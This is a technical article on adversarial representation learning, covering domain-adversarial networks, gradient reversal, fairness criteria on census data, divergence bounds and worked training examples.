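# Adversarial domain adaptation and the censoring of sensitive information in learned representations

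## Representations, domains and sensitive attributes

Adversarial representation learning is a method in machine learning for keeping a chosen piece of information out of the inner workings of a neural network. A network turns each input, such as a photograph or a person's census record, into a list of numbers and computes its answer from that list. The list usually holds more than the answer needs: which camera took the photograph, say, or whether the person is a man or a woman. To remove such a variable, engineers train a second network to predict it from the list, and at the same time train the first network to make that prediction fail. The method has two main uses. One is to carry a classifier over from the data on which it learned to data of another kind. The other is to stop decisions from depending on gender or race, or to stop stored data from revealing them. (The phrase "adversarial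 training" more often means training on deliberately distorted inputs so that a network withstands attack, which is a separate subject.)

### A small network

Take a network that reads handwritten digits. Its input x is an image of 28 by 28 pixels, which makes 784 numbers. The first part of the network, the **encoder**, multiplies these by a matrix of weights W, adds a vector b, and squeezes each result into the range from 0 to 1 with an S-shaped function, the sigmoid:

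z = sigmoid(Wx + b)

The vector z is the **representation**. If z has 100 entries, the encoder has replaced 784 pixel values with 100 numbers. The second part, the **task predictor**, receives only z. It computes Vz + c, with its own weights V and c, and the softmax function turns the ten results into ten probabilities, one per digit, that add up to 1. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) explain their method on a network of this shape in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*. In practice the encoder, which some papers call the feature extractor, has many layers, and the designer chooses which layer's output is the representation.

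The weights W and V start at random values. For each training image, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the right digit, so it is about 0.1 if that probability was 0.9 and 2.3 if it was 0.1. Backpropagation works backwards through the layers to compute the gradient, which is the set of slopes showing how fast the loss would rise if each of the network's 79,510 weights alone were increased. Gradient descent moves every weight a small step against its slope, then repeats this with the next images, many thousands of times. Backpropagation computes the encoder's slopes through the task predictor, so training shapes z to suit the task but has no step that removes other information from z.

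A third part, the **adversary**, can be added to the same network. It is a classifier that takes z and predicts the variable to hide. Training adjusts the adversary's weights to lower its error and the encoder's weights to raise it, and a gradient reversal layer allows both to be done in one backward pass. The representation is invariant if z has the same distribution for every value of the hidden variable, in which case the adversary can do no better than chance.

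### Two problems

Suppose the digit reader was trained on MNIST, a collection of scanned handwritten digits in white on plain black, and must now read house numbers in street photographs, such as those in SVHN. The photographs have colour, shadows, printed typefaces and bits of neighbouring digits, so much of what the encoder learned from the scans no longer applies. A **domain** is a distribution from which data come. The scans are the source domain, for which labels exist, and the photographs are the target domain, for which the engineer has images but no labels. Because labels cost money, the task is to reach a low error rate on the target without them. Ganin and colleagues give other examples, such as training on synthetic images, which come already labelled, for use on real ones, or training on film reviews for use on book reviews. They propose learning a representation from which a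 classifier cannot tell the two domains apart, so that a task predictor trained on one may also work on the other.

The second problem is to predict income without regard to gender. It is usually tested on Adult, a dataset from a 1994 US Census survey, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. *Proxy Non-Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (2017) considers a bank that trains a model on these records and grants loans to people with a high predicted income. Gender is then the **sensitive attribute**, a variable that the decision or the representation should not reveal. Hundreds of fairness papers have used Adult, but Ding, Hardt and colleagues rebuilt it from the original census sources and found peculiarities that limit how far results on it generalize to other data.

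### Why deleting the column fails

On these census records, deleting the gender column before training barely changes the gap between men and women in a classifier's predictions. Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, used 48,842 of the records, in which the share of high earners is 19.45 percentage points larger among men than among women. A decision tree with access to the sex column put men in the high-income class 16.48 points more often than women. Without the column, the gap was 16.65 points. *A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports that removing gender from Adult left both accuracy and the disparity between men and women almost unchanged for several kinds of algorithm.

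The reason is that other columns predict gender, which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) call "redundant encodings" in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. Adult has a column called "relationship", and the dataset's page at UCI, the repository that hosts it, lists "Husband" and "Wife" among the possible values. The first question in the bank example's decision tree was about this column. Such a column is a proxy. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) gives names on a CV and browsing history as other examples.

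Cornacchia, Anelli and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactual Reasoning for Bias Evaluation and Detection in a Fairness under Unawareness*, tested the effect of deleting the proxies as well. They first removed only gender and marital status from Adult and trained classifiers to predict gender from the rest. The best reached about 85% accuracy, where always answering "male" would give 68%. Then they also removed age, race and every column whose correlation with a sensitive one exceeded 0.35. Six columns remained: years of education, occupation, type of employer, capital gains, capital losses and weekly hours. Accuracy on gender fell to about 75%, close to the 68% baseline, but given one man and one woman at random, the classifier still ranked the man as the likelier male about 80% of the time, where chance gives 50%. The deletions therefore left a good part of the information about gender in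 place, while the best income predictor's accuracy dropped from 87.0% to 83.8%. Columns that are each only weakly related to gender can still reveal it in combination, and Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, acknowledges that a test that examines one column at a time can miss this.

Deleting the sensitive column sometimes helps. On Dutch census data from 2001, where the task was to predict who holds a prestigious job, Kamiran and Calders found that dropping the sex column reduced the gap between men and women from 34.9 to 17.9 points. The effect of deletion depends on how much the remaining columns reveal about the sensitive attribute, which deletion alone does not show. A learned representation allows finer control, because the encoder can keep the part of "relationship" or "occupation" that is related to income and discard some of the part that is related to gender.

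### One form, three aims

Let the variable to hide be called s. In the digit problem, s is 0 for a scan and 1 for a photograph, and in the income problem it is 0 for a woman and 1 for a man. Both problems need an encoder whose output z lets a task predictor find the label y but gives an adversary no help in finding s. In *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, Edwards and Storkey (2015) remark that the different values of a sensitive variable can be thought of as different domains. They also point out that hiding s is trivial unless z must also stay useful, since an encoder that outputs the same vector for every input hides everything.

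The income records have labels for both men and women, so an engineer can measure how much hiding sex reduces prediction accuracy. But the street photographs have no labels, so an engineer cannot check from the training data whether z still separates a 3 from an 8 in those photographs.

The purposes differ too. For the digit reader, hiding the domain is only a means to accuracy on the photographs, and a trace of the domain left in z harms nobody. The bank's purpose is a fair decision, so it matters who gets a loan. In other cases the purpose is to keep information secret from whoever receives the representation. Edwards and Storkey have in mind licence plates in photographs and doctors' annotations on X-ray images. A recipient can train any classifier on the representation, so secrecy should be tested with an attacker, a new classifier trained after the encoder is fixed, and not just with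 the adversary used in training.

Fairness can become a question of secrecy when one party builds a representation and others use it. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) proposes that an impartial party, perhaps a regulator, build the representation and that companies build their own classifiers on top of it. *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (Madras, Creager and colleagues, 2018) starts from a similar situation, in which third parties with unknown objectives use the representation. Whoever builds it cannot inspect decisions that do not exist yet. But if the representation z is statistically independent of the sensitive attribute s, then so is every decision computed from z alone. The converse does not hold, because a task predictor could ignore an entry of z that records gender and make decisions independent of gender, while anyone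 who saw z could still read the gender from it.

### Three criteria of fairness

People still disagree about what makes a decision fair, and three statistical criteria recur in this literature. Here, ŷ = 1 means a positive decision, such as granting a loan, and y = 1 means the good outcome, that the applicant would repay.

- **Demographic parity** (also called statistical parity) requires the same rate of positive decisions in each group: P(ŷ = 1 | s = 0) = P(ŷ = 1 | s = 1).
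- **Equalized odds** requires this equality separately among those who would repay and among those who would default. The groups then have the same true-positive rate (the share of good applicants whom the bank approves) and the same false-positive rate (the share of bad applicants whom it approves).
- **Equal opportunity** requires only the same true-positive rate.

Hardt and colleagues introduced equalized odds and equal opportunity as alternatives to demographic parity. A hypothetical bank has 100 male and 100 female applicants, of whom 60 men and 30 women would repay a loan. The bank keeps its treatment of the men fixed and considers three rules for the women.

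| Applicants | Approved among those who would repay | Approved among those who would default | Approved in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 48 of 60 (80%) | 8 of 40 (20%) | 56 of 100 |
| Women, rule A | 24 of 30 (80%) | 14 of 70 (20%) | 38 of 100 |
| Women, rule B | 24 of 30 (80%) | 7 of 70 (10%) | 31 of 100 |
| Women, rule C | 30 of 30 (100%) | 26 of 70 (37%) | 56 of 100 |

Rule A satisfies equalized odds, and therefore equal opportunity, but not demographic parity, because it approves 56% of men and 38% of women. Rule B satisfies only equal opportunity. It violates equalized odds because a woman who would default is half as likely to get a loan as a man who would default. Rule C satisfies demographic parity but violates the other two criteria. It approves 26 women who would default and rejects 12 men who would repay.

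Hardt and colleagues object to demographic parity on this ground, among others. A bank that could foresee every outcome would approve 60 men and 30 women, which equalized odds allows but demographic parity does not. Their argument is strong when y records a fact such as repayment, but weaker when y records someone's earlier judgement. Kamiran and Calders describe an employment bureau whose files favour white men for senior posts. Checking a model for equalized odds against those files means treating the bureau's past preferences as correct, whereas demographic parity at least does not depend on them.

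An encoder that makes the representation z independent of the sensitive attribute s guarantees demographic parity. It does not generally guarantee equal opportunity or equalized odds, because z can be independent of s across all loan applicants but still depend on s among those who would repay. Madras and colleagues therefore use a different adversarial training objective for each criterion.

### Origins

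The idea of training networks against each other to shape a representation goes back to Jürgen Schmidhuber's predictability minimization, which he set out in a 1991 report and then in *Learning Factorial Codes by Predictability Minimization* (1992). He gave each unit a predictor that learned to guess its value from the other units, and trained the units to make the guesses fail so that the units would become statistically independent. He could compute the gradient once and flip its sign for either the predictors or the units. In 2013 Zemel and colleagues introduced the aim of hiding group membership, but did not use an adversary. Their encoder assigns each person probabilities over a set of prototypes, and a penalty grows when the average probabilities of the two groups differ. In 2014 Ian Goodfellow and colleagues published generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces artificial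 samples and another learns to tell them from real data. In *Unsupervised Minimax* (2019), Schmidhuber describes these as an application of another of his ideas, from 1990. Domain-adversarial networks appeared in a 2014 workshop report by Hana Ajakan and colleagues and a 2015 conference paper by Yaroslav Ganin and Victor Lempitsky, which the two groups then combined into one long article. Ganin and colleagues derived the method from earlier theory on when a classifier carries over to new data, and described Goodfellow's idea as related. Later in 2015 Edwards and Storkey replaced the domain label with a sensitive attribute. They credited the domain-adaptation work as their inspiration and left a closer study of the connection to another paper.

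## How a classifier measures the difference between two groups

If an adversary can predict gender from the representation z with few mistakes, then men and women must have different distributions of z. The adversary's error rate therefore measures how far apart the two distributions are. Suppose a classifier receives z for 1,000 women and 1,000 men, and answers "man" for 500 of the women and 700 of the men. Its positive rate in a group is the share of that group for which it outputs 1, which here means "man". The positive rate is 0.5 for women and 0.7 for men, a gap of 0.2. The classifier is wrong about 500 women and 300 men, so its error rate is 800/2,000, or 0.4.

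### The H-divergence

The **H-divergence** is twice the largest gap in positive rates that any classifier h in a chosen class H can produce:

d_H = 2 × max over h in H of |P(h(z) = 1 | s = 0) − P(h(z) = 1 | s = 1)|

The divergence lies between 0 and 2 and depends on H, the set of classifiers considered. H might contain every classifier that divides the space of representations with a flat boundary, or every neural network of a certain shape. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* that this choice matters. If H contains only the two classifiers that give everyone the same answer, the divergence is 0 for any pair of groups, but if it contains every possible classifier, the divergence is 0 only when the two distributions are identical.

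If H contains every possible classifier, nobody can estimate its divergence from a sample. Some classifier in H labels exactly the 1,000 men in the sample "man" and nobody else, so the measured gap would be 1 even if the two distributions were the same. This is one reason Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, restrict H to a class of limited complexity.

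To get from error to divergence, treat h(z) = 1 as the guess that s = 1, and let ε be the average of the error rates in the two groups. The positive rate in group 1 is one minus the error rate there, and the positive rate in group 0 is itself an error rate. The first minus the second is therefore 1 − 2ε, and the classifier with the smallest error has the largest gap:

d_H = 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is the smallest error in H

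This requires H to be symmetric, meaning that for every classifier it also contains the one that gives the opposite answers.

Finding the classifier with the smallest error is computationally intractable, even among classifiers with flat boundaries. In practice, engineers train one classifier, measure its error on held-out data, and put that error into the same formula. The result is called the **proxy A-distance**.

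| Error ε | Proxy A-distance 2(1 − 2ε) | Gap in positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (chance) | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 0.8 |

Training may not find the best classifier in its class, so apart from sampling noise, the proxy can only underestimate the distance. The error used in the formula must be the average of the two groups' error rates. In the census records, where 68% of people are men, a classifier that always answers "male" has an ordinary error of 0.32, which the formula would turn into a distance of 0.72 even though the classifier has learned nothing. Its balanced error is 0.5, which gives a distance of 0.

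### A bound on the error in a new domain

Ben-David and colleagues used this divergence to limit the error of a classifier that learns in one domain and works in another. Write ε_S(h) for the error of a task predictor h on the source domain and ε_T(h) for its error on the target domain. In words, the target error is at most the source error, plus a divergence between the domains, plus the error of the best classifier that could serve both, plus terms for the limited size of the samples:

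ε_T(h) ≤ ε_S(h) + ½ d_HΔH + β + sampling terms

Here β is the smallest value of ε_S + ε_T that a single classifier h* in H can reach. Ben-David and colleagues call it λ, but this report follows Ganin and colleagues in writing β, because λ denotes the weight on the adversary's loss in adversarial training. For each pair of classifiers in H, the class HΔH contains a classifier that outputs 1 where the two disagree. With a source error of 5%, a divergence of 0.4 and a β of 2%, the target error is at most 27% before sampling terms are added.

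The proof takes three steps for a task with two labels:

1. Where h is wrong on a target input, either h* is wrong too or the two disagree. So ε_T(h) is at most ε_T(h*) plus the rate at which h and h* disagree on the target.
2. By the definition of the divergence, that rate exceeds their rate of disagreement on the source by at most ½ d_HΔH.
3. Where h and h* disagree on a source input, one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement there is at most ε_S(h) + ε_S(h*).

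Adding these up gives the bound, since ε_S(h*) + ε_T(h*) is β.

An engineer can measure the source error and can estimate the divergence from unlabelled data, and adversarial training is designed to reduce both. But β depends on the missing target labels. Ben-David and colleagues remark that anyone with enough target labels to estimate β would not need to adapt a source classifier. For product reviews, they assume β is negligible because a classifier that recognises positive and negative words should work for any product. When the classifiers act on a learned representation, β also changes with the encoder. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which matching the domains raises β from 0 to 1.

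The sampling terms depend on the number of examples and on the VC dimension of H, which is the largest number of points that the class can label in every possible way. At ordinary sample sizes, these terms are so large that the bound gives no useful numerical guarantee. The review experiments used linear classifiers with a VC dimension of 1,601 and between 5,000 and 6,000 unlabelled reviews per product type. With 5,000 reviews from each domain and 95% confidence, the sampling term for the divergence alone is almost 10, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Reducing that term to 0.1 would require nearly 100 million reviews from each domain.

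This still leaves advice on what to look for in a representation, and some evidence supports it. In *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation* (2006), Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues trained a program to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, using 100 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*, and tested it on biomedical abstracts. They compared the original features with two ways of reducing them to 200 numbers. One was random, and the other was structural correspondence learning, which relates words to features that are common in both kinds of text.

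| Representation | Proxy A-distance | Training loss on source | Error on target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original 3 million features | 1.796 | 0.003 | 25.3% |
| Random projection | 0.223 | 0.254 | 56.1% |
| Structural correspondence learning | 0.211 | 0.070 | 21.6% |

A classifier using the original features could tell the two kinds of text apart with an error of about 5%. The random projection hid the difference almost as well as the third representation did, but lost the information needed for the task. Only the third representation both hid the difference and kept that information, and it had the lowest target error. The comparison covered only three representations.

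Ganin and colleagues later measured the proxy distance between types of Amazon review by training linear classifiers on half of the representations and taking the lowest error on the other half. Domain-adversarial training reduced the distance. An older method, which learns to reconstruct reviews from corrupted copies, increased the distance compared with the raw data, even though it helped classifiers adapt. Ganin and colleagues say this seems to contradict the theory, but strictly it doesn't, because the theory gives only an upper bound on the error, so the error can be low when the divergence is high. The result shows that a classifier can improve without a smaller distance.

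### What the adversary must be able to compute

The divergence in the bound is defined for a particular class of classifiers, and an adversary from a weaker class can miss differences that affect the task predictor. For example, if the task predictor has several layers and the adversary can only draw a flat boundary, the encoder could make the two domains indistinguishable to the adversary while they still differed across the curved boundary that the task predictor uses. Ganin and colleagues therefore say that the adversary's class should include the task predictor's.

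Even this is not enough for the domain bound. Step 2 of the proof compares the domains on the region where two task predictors disagree, and a class that contains both predictors need not contain a classifier for that region. The 2006 paper's proof already compares the domains on regions of disagreement, but the paper states its bound with d_H, the version that Ganin and colleagues quote. The 2010 version uses d_HΔH. In *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*, Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) assume the stricter condition that the adversary's class contains HΔH, where H is the task predictor's class. They describe a network that would meet this condition, with two copies of the task predictor side by side, followed by a small network that learns to output 1 when the copies differ. The best adversary of this kind gives an upper bound on d_HΔH, but training may fail to find it even when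 the condition holds.

### A limit on the gap between groups

Fairness needs only the simpler condition. Edwards and Storkey prove that if a decision rule η takes only z as input and belongs to a symmetric class H, then its gap in positive rates between two groups is at most half the H-divergence:

|P(η(z) = 1 | s = 0) − P(η(z) = 1 | s = 1)| ≤ ½ d_H

The lemma holds because the left side is the gap of one member of H, and ½ d_H is by definition the largest gap of any member. Edwards and Storkey state the lemma for the people in a sample, so a claim about new applicants also needs a term for sampling error.

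If the best classifier in H predicts gender with a balanced error of 0.4, the divergence is 0.4 and no decision rule in H can have a gap above 0.2. Under one of its rules, the hypothetical bank approves 56% of men and 31% of women. Someone who saw only those decisions and guessed "man" for everyone approved and "woman" for everyone rejected would be wrong for 44% of men and 31% of women, a balanced error of 0.375. This is below 0.4, so no rule in H that sees only z can make those decisions. The limit would allow a rule that approves 56% of men and 38% of women, since its gap is 0.18.

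The limit is also tight, because the classifier that best predicts gender could itself serve as the decision rule. Using the lemma therefore requires knowing the best error in H, and the adversary's error is only an upper estimate of it. If the adversary reaches an error of 0.45 where a better-trained one would reach 0.4, the engineer will believe the gap cannot exceed 0.1 when it can be as large as 0.2.

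### The adversary's loss as a measure of information

During training, the adversary outputs a probability q(s|z) for each group s. Its loss is the cross-entropy, the average of −log q(s|z) over the data.

The entropy H(S), which has nothing to do with the class H, is the lowest average loss possible for a guesser who never sees z. For two groups of equal size it is log 2, or about 0.693 with natural logarithms. The conditional entropy H(S|Z) is the loss of an ideal adversary, one that sees z and outputs the true probability p(s|z). The difference between them is the **mutual information**, the amount that Z reveals about S:

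I(Z;S) = H(S) − H(S|Z)

It is zero exactly when the representation is independent of the sensitive attribute.

A real adversary outputs q instead of p. Since −log q equals −log p + log(p/q), averaging over the data gives

cross-entropy = H(S|Z) + average of log(p/q)

The last term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is never negative and is zero only if q equals p. The adversary's loss is therefore at least H(S|Z), and H(S) minus that loss is at most I(Z;S). *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (Gupta, Ferber and colleagues, 2021) uses this identity, and *SoFaiR* (2022) derives the same lower bound on I(Z;S). If the two groups are equal in size and the adversary's loss is 0.60, z holds at least 0.09 nats of information about the group and could hold as much as 0.693.

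The same quantity appears in the theory of generative adversarial networks. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) showed that the ideal classifier for telling samples of a distribution P₁ from equally many samples of P₀ outputs P₁(z) / (P₀(z) + P₁(z)) as the probability that a sample z came from P₁. *KGAN* (2017) derives this classifier's cross-entropy as log 2 − JS(P₀, P₁), where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergences from P₀ and from P₁ to their half-and-half mixture. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes that JS lies between 0 and log 2. So for groups of equal size, the mutual information is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between their representations, and an encoder that raises an ideal adversary's loss reduces this divergence.

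Mutual information also limits how unequal later decisions can be. Gupta and colleagues prove that, for any decision rule that uses only z, I(Z;S) is at least some strictly increasing function of the gap in positive rates. Their result, unlike the lemma of Edwards and Storkey, needs no class H, and *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference* (2025) builds on it. For two groups of equal size, a simple version follows from Fano's inequality, which relates error to information. A rule with gap Δ lets an observer guess the group with an error of (1 − Δ)/2, so I(Z;S) is at least Δ²/2 and the gap is at most √(2 I(Z;S)).

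Because the formula squares the gap, a loss close to chance can still allow a large gap. Suppose z is a single number that equals 1 for 40% of women and 60% of men, and 0 for everyone else. An ideal adversary has a loss of 0.673, only 3% below the 0.693 it would get by guessing. The mutual information is only 0.02, but a bank that approves everyone with z = 1 has a gap of 20 percentage points between its approval rates for men and women. To guarantee a gap of at most 5 points with this formula, an engineer would have to reduce the mutual information to 0.00125.

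### Why an adversary at chance proves little

An adversary can predict the sensitive attribute better than chance on new data only if the representation z contains information about it. When the adversary fails, z may still contain any amount of this information, because the loss gives only a lower bound on that amount, which in this case is zero.

A simple adversary can give an estimate of zero information even when the representation z fully determines gender. Suppose z has two entries, each 0 or 1. For women the entries are equal, (0,0) or (1,1), and for men they differ, (0,1) or (1,0), with both pairs equally likely within each group. Let the adversary be a single sigmoid unit, sigmoid(u·z + c), the form that Ganin and colleagues use in their smallest network. Each entry is 1 for half the women and half the men, so neither entry alone helps predict gender. The gradient of the adversary's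 loss is zero at u = 0 and c = 0, and the loss is convex, so training can do no better. The adversary then outputs 0.5 for everyone, its loss is log 2, and the estimate of the information is zero.

The representation z reveals gender completely. A network with one hidden layer can identify it by checking whether the two entries are equal, and a bank that approved applicants with unequal entries would accept every man and reject every woman. A straight line separating (1,1) from the other points would also do better than this adversary, because it would identify half the women and misclassify no men, for a balanced error of 0.25. The adversary does not find this boundary because it minimizes cross-entropy, not the number of mistakes. Since its weights u are zero, it sends no gradient back to the encoder, so adversarial training would leave the representation unchanged.

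A more powerful adversary would solve this case, but the general difficulty remains. *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018) defines an upper limit on the information and, because this limit cannot be computed directly, uses an adversary to estimate it. The estimate falls short of the limit unless the adversary is globally optimal, which ordinary neural network training cannot guarantee. *Invariant Representations without Adversarial Training* (2018) attributes part of the error in adversarial methods to this shortfall and suggests training the adversary for longer. Training new attackers can also raise the lower bound, but even if they all fail, a different classifier might succeed.

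## The gradient reversal layer and the training game

Ganin and Lempitsky write adversarial training as a single function of the encoder weights θ_e, the task predictor weights θ_t and the adversary weights θ_a.

E(θ_e, θ_t, θ_a) = L_task(θ_e, θ_t) − λ L_adv(θ_e, θ_a)

L_task is the task predictor's cross-entropy on the labelled examples. L_adv is the adversary's cross-entropy on all examples, because the engineer knows which domain each image came from even when the digit is unlabelled. The weight λ sets how much the adversary's loss counts.

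Training looks for a saddle point of E. On a mountain pass, the highest point of the road is also the lowest point of the ridge, and E has the same shape at a saddle point. Changing the encoder and task predictor cannot lower it, and changing the adversary cannot raise it. Since L_adv has a minus sign in front of it, the adversary raises E by lowering its own loss. With a learning rate μ, each training step makes three updates:

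- **Encoder:** θ_e ← θ_e − μ (∂L_task/∂θ_e − λ ∂L_adv/∂θ_e)
- **Task predictor:** θ_t ← θ_t − μ ∂L_task/∂θ_t
- **Adversary:** θ_a ← θ_a − μ ∂L_adv/∂θ_a

The task predictor and the adversary follow ordinary gradient descent. The encoder combines gradient descent on the task loss with gradient ascent on the adversary's loss.

### The reversal layer

Standard software for neural networks adds up the losses, computes the gradient of the total and updates every weight to reduce that total. It has no built-in way to subtract the adversary's gradient in the encoder only. A gradient reversal layer, placed between the encoder and the adversary, does this. It passes z on unchanged in the forward pass and multiplies the gradient by −λ in the backward pass. It has no weights of its own.

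```
reverse, forward:   output = z
reverse, backward:  gradient for encoder = −λ × gradient from adversary

for each batch of inputs x, task labels y and domain labels s:
    z         = encoder(x)
    task_loss = cross_entropy(task_predictor(z), y)     # labelled examples only
    adv_loss  = cross_entropy(adversary(reverse(z)), s) # all examples
    compute the gradient of task_loss + adv_loss
    move every weight against its gradient
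```

In their image experiments, Ganin and colleagues used batches of 128 images, half from each domain. After training, the engineer discards the adversary and the reversal layer, and uses the encoder and task predictor like any other network.

The two original papers place λ differently. In the 2014 version, the layer multiplies the gradient by −λ, as above. In the later article, the layer multiplies the gradient by −1 and λ multiplies the adversary's loss, so λ also scales the adversary's steps. The later article also prints the combined formula with a minus sign before the adversary's loss, where the 2014 version correctly has a plus sign. Using the minus sign together with a reversal layer would train the adversary to misclassify the domain and the encoder to reveal it.

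A network with two weights and no task predictor is small enough to work through by hand. The encoder computes z = wx with w = 1, and the adversary outputs sigmoid(uz) with u = 2 as the probability that the domain label is 1. The input x and its domain label are both 1, the learning rate is 0.1, and λ is 1.

1. The representation is z = 1, and the adversary outputs sigmoid(2) = 0.881. Its loss is −log 0.881, or 0.127.
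2. The slope of this loss with respect to uz is the output minus the label, 0.881 − 1 = −0.119.
3. The slope for the adversary's weight is −0.119 × z = −0.119. Gradient descent raises u from 2 to about 2.012, which makes the adversary slightly more accurate.
4. The slope for z is −0.119 × u = −0.238. The reversal layer turns this into +0.238, so the encoder's weight falls from 1 to about 0.976. Without the layer it would have risen to 1.024.

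After this step the adversary's output for the same input is 0.877, so its loss has risen slightly. The encoder's change outweighed the adversary's because the encoder's gradient was twice as large.

### Why the adversary must keep learning

A second input, −1, with domain label 0, produces the same gradients by symmetry, so the average step is the same as the one above. If the engineer freezes the adversary at u = 2 and trains only the encoder to raise the adversary's loss, the encoder's weight w falls to 0 and keeps falling, because the loss keeps rising as w becomes negative. At w = −1, the adversary assigns a probability of 0.881 to the wrong domain for both inputs. But z is now −1 for one domain and 1 for the other, so it still reveals the domain as fully as it did at the start. A new adversary with a weight of −2 would predict the domain as well as the old one did at first.

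Raff and Sylvester (2018), in *Gradient Reversal Against Discrimination*, describe a similar failure in a network whose loss penalizes every correct prediction of a sensitive attribute. The network could learn features that predict the attribute well and then "throw the game" by inverting the answer in one of its last layers. The loss would be low even though the task predictor could still use those features. Raff and Sylvester therefore train the attribute branch to predict correctly, and reverse its gradient only where it enters the shared layers.

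If the adversary keeps learning, inverting the code doesn't help the encoder for long, because the adversary's weight will change sign too. Training can still fail to settle where it should. In the two-input example, let q be the probability that the adversary gives to the correct domain. Each step adds μ(1 − q)w to u and subtracts μ(1 − q)u from w. If we plot u against w, each step is at a right angle to the line from the origin to the current point, so with very small steps the weights move in a circle around (0, 0). The encoder's weight reaches 0, where z hides the domain completely, but by then u is about 2.24 and its gradient pushes w on into negative values. Steps of ordinary size follow the tangent and end slightly outside the circle, so the weights slowly spiral outwards. The step worked above raised u² + w² from 5 to 5.0007.

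Fully training the adversary after every encoder step does not help here either. The two domains are perfectly separable as long as w is not 0, so the best u is infinitely large. At u = 20, the gradient reaching the encoder is already about 0.00000004, so the encoder practically stops learning.

### One pass or alternating turns

With a reversal layer, each batch takes one forward and one backward pass, which update all the weights together. The alternative is to update the adversary and the rest of the network in turn. *Querying Counterfactuals on Tissue Graphs with Supervised Disentanglement* (2026) gives a typical procedure, which freezes the encoder and updates the adversary to lower its loss, then freezes the adversary and updates the rest of the network to lower the task losses minus λ times the adversary's loss.

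The encoder's gradient has the same formula in both schemes, but when the two networks take turns, it is computed using the adversary's already updated weights. In the hand-worked step, this changes the encoder's new weight only in the fourth decimal place. The effect is larger over many steps. The weights still circle, but the outward drift of the spiral cancels to leading order over each revolution.

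Alternating lets the engineer give the encoder a different loss from the adversary's and train the adversary for several steps per encoder step. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which uses an adversary to learn a reward for language models, notes that one adversary update per step leaves the adversary under-trained and its signal noisy. Its remedy includes several adversary updates per step and a store of older examples to train on. *Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (2026), also on language models, reports that training in separate phases worked better than gradient reversal.

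*Adversarial Learned Fair Representations using Dampening and Stacking* (Knobbout, 2022) describes the risks of taking too few or too many adversary steps per encoder step. If the adversary and encoder take one step each, a large adversary may never become competent, because the encoder keeps changing before the adversary converges. If the adversary takes many steps, training is slow and the adversary may become so accurate that the encoder receives almost no gradient from it.

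### Three losses for the encoder

In the worked step, the encoder receives a gradient of only 0.238, although the adversary predicts the domain well and z needs a large change. The reversed gradient has size u(1 − q), so it shrinks towards zero as q approaches 1, which is called saturation. Tzeng, Saenko and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Discriminative Domain Adaptation*, say that saturation causes trouble early in training, when the adversary learns quickly and the gradient vanishes. They compare the reversed loss with two other encoder losses. The adversary trains on the true domain labels in all three cases.

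- **Reversed:** the encoder raises the adversary's loss, −log q.
- **Flipped-label:** the encoder lowers the loss that the adversary would have if the domain labels were swapped, −log(1 − q). Generative adversarial networks usually train their generator this way.
- **Uniform:** the encoder lowers the cross-entropy between the adversary's output and an even split, −½ log q − ½ log(1 − q).

*Mitigating Information Leakage in Image Representations* (2019) proposes a loss similar to the uniform loss, in which the encoder maximizes the entropy of the adversary's output. Both losses are lowest when the adversary outputs 0.5, but their gradients differ. The table gives the gradient on z when the input's domain label is 1 and the adversary's weight is 2. A positive gradient means that training lowers z, which reduces the probability the adversary assigns to the correct domain.

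| Adversary's probability for the correct domain | Reversed | Flipped-label | Uniform | Maximum entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.999 | 0.002 | 1.998 | 0.998 | 0.014 |
| 0.881 | 0.238 | 1.762 | 0.762 | 0.420 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.119 | 1.762 | 0.238 | −0.762 | −0.420 |

When the domain classifier assigns a probability of 0.881 to the correct domain, flipping the label gives a gradient of 1.76 instead of 0.238, about seven times as large. One step with the flipped label would reduce the encoder's weight from 1 to 0.824, while one step with the reversed gradient reduces it only to 0.976. At a probability of 0.999, the flipped-label gradient is about a thousand times as large. The maximum-entropy loss also saturates, but the uniform loss does not.

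Tzeng and colleagues say that the flipped-label loss leads to oscillation when the representations of both domains can change, because the adversary can respond to any change by flipping the sign of its prediction. As the last two rows of the table show, the flipped-label and reversed losses both still push z strongly when the adversary outputs 0.5 and so cannot tell the domains apart. They keep pushing z the same way once the adversary is wrong. The uniform loss has no gradient at 0.5, and past that point it pushes z back. Tzeng and colleagues use flipped labels in their own method but hold the source representation fixed, so only the target representation changes.

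With the uniform loss, training against even the frozen adversary in the two-input example would bring the encoder's weight to 0 and keep it there. In a larger network, a frozen adversary would not be enough, because the encoder could minimize the loss by moving the information into entries of z that the adversary does not use.

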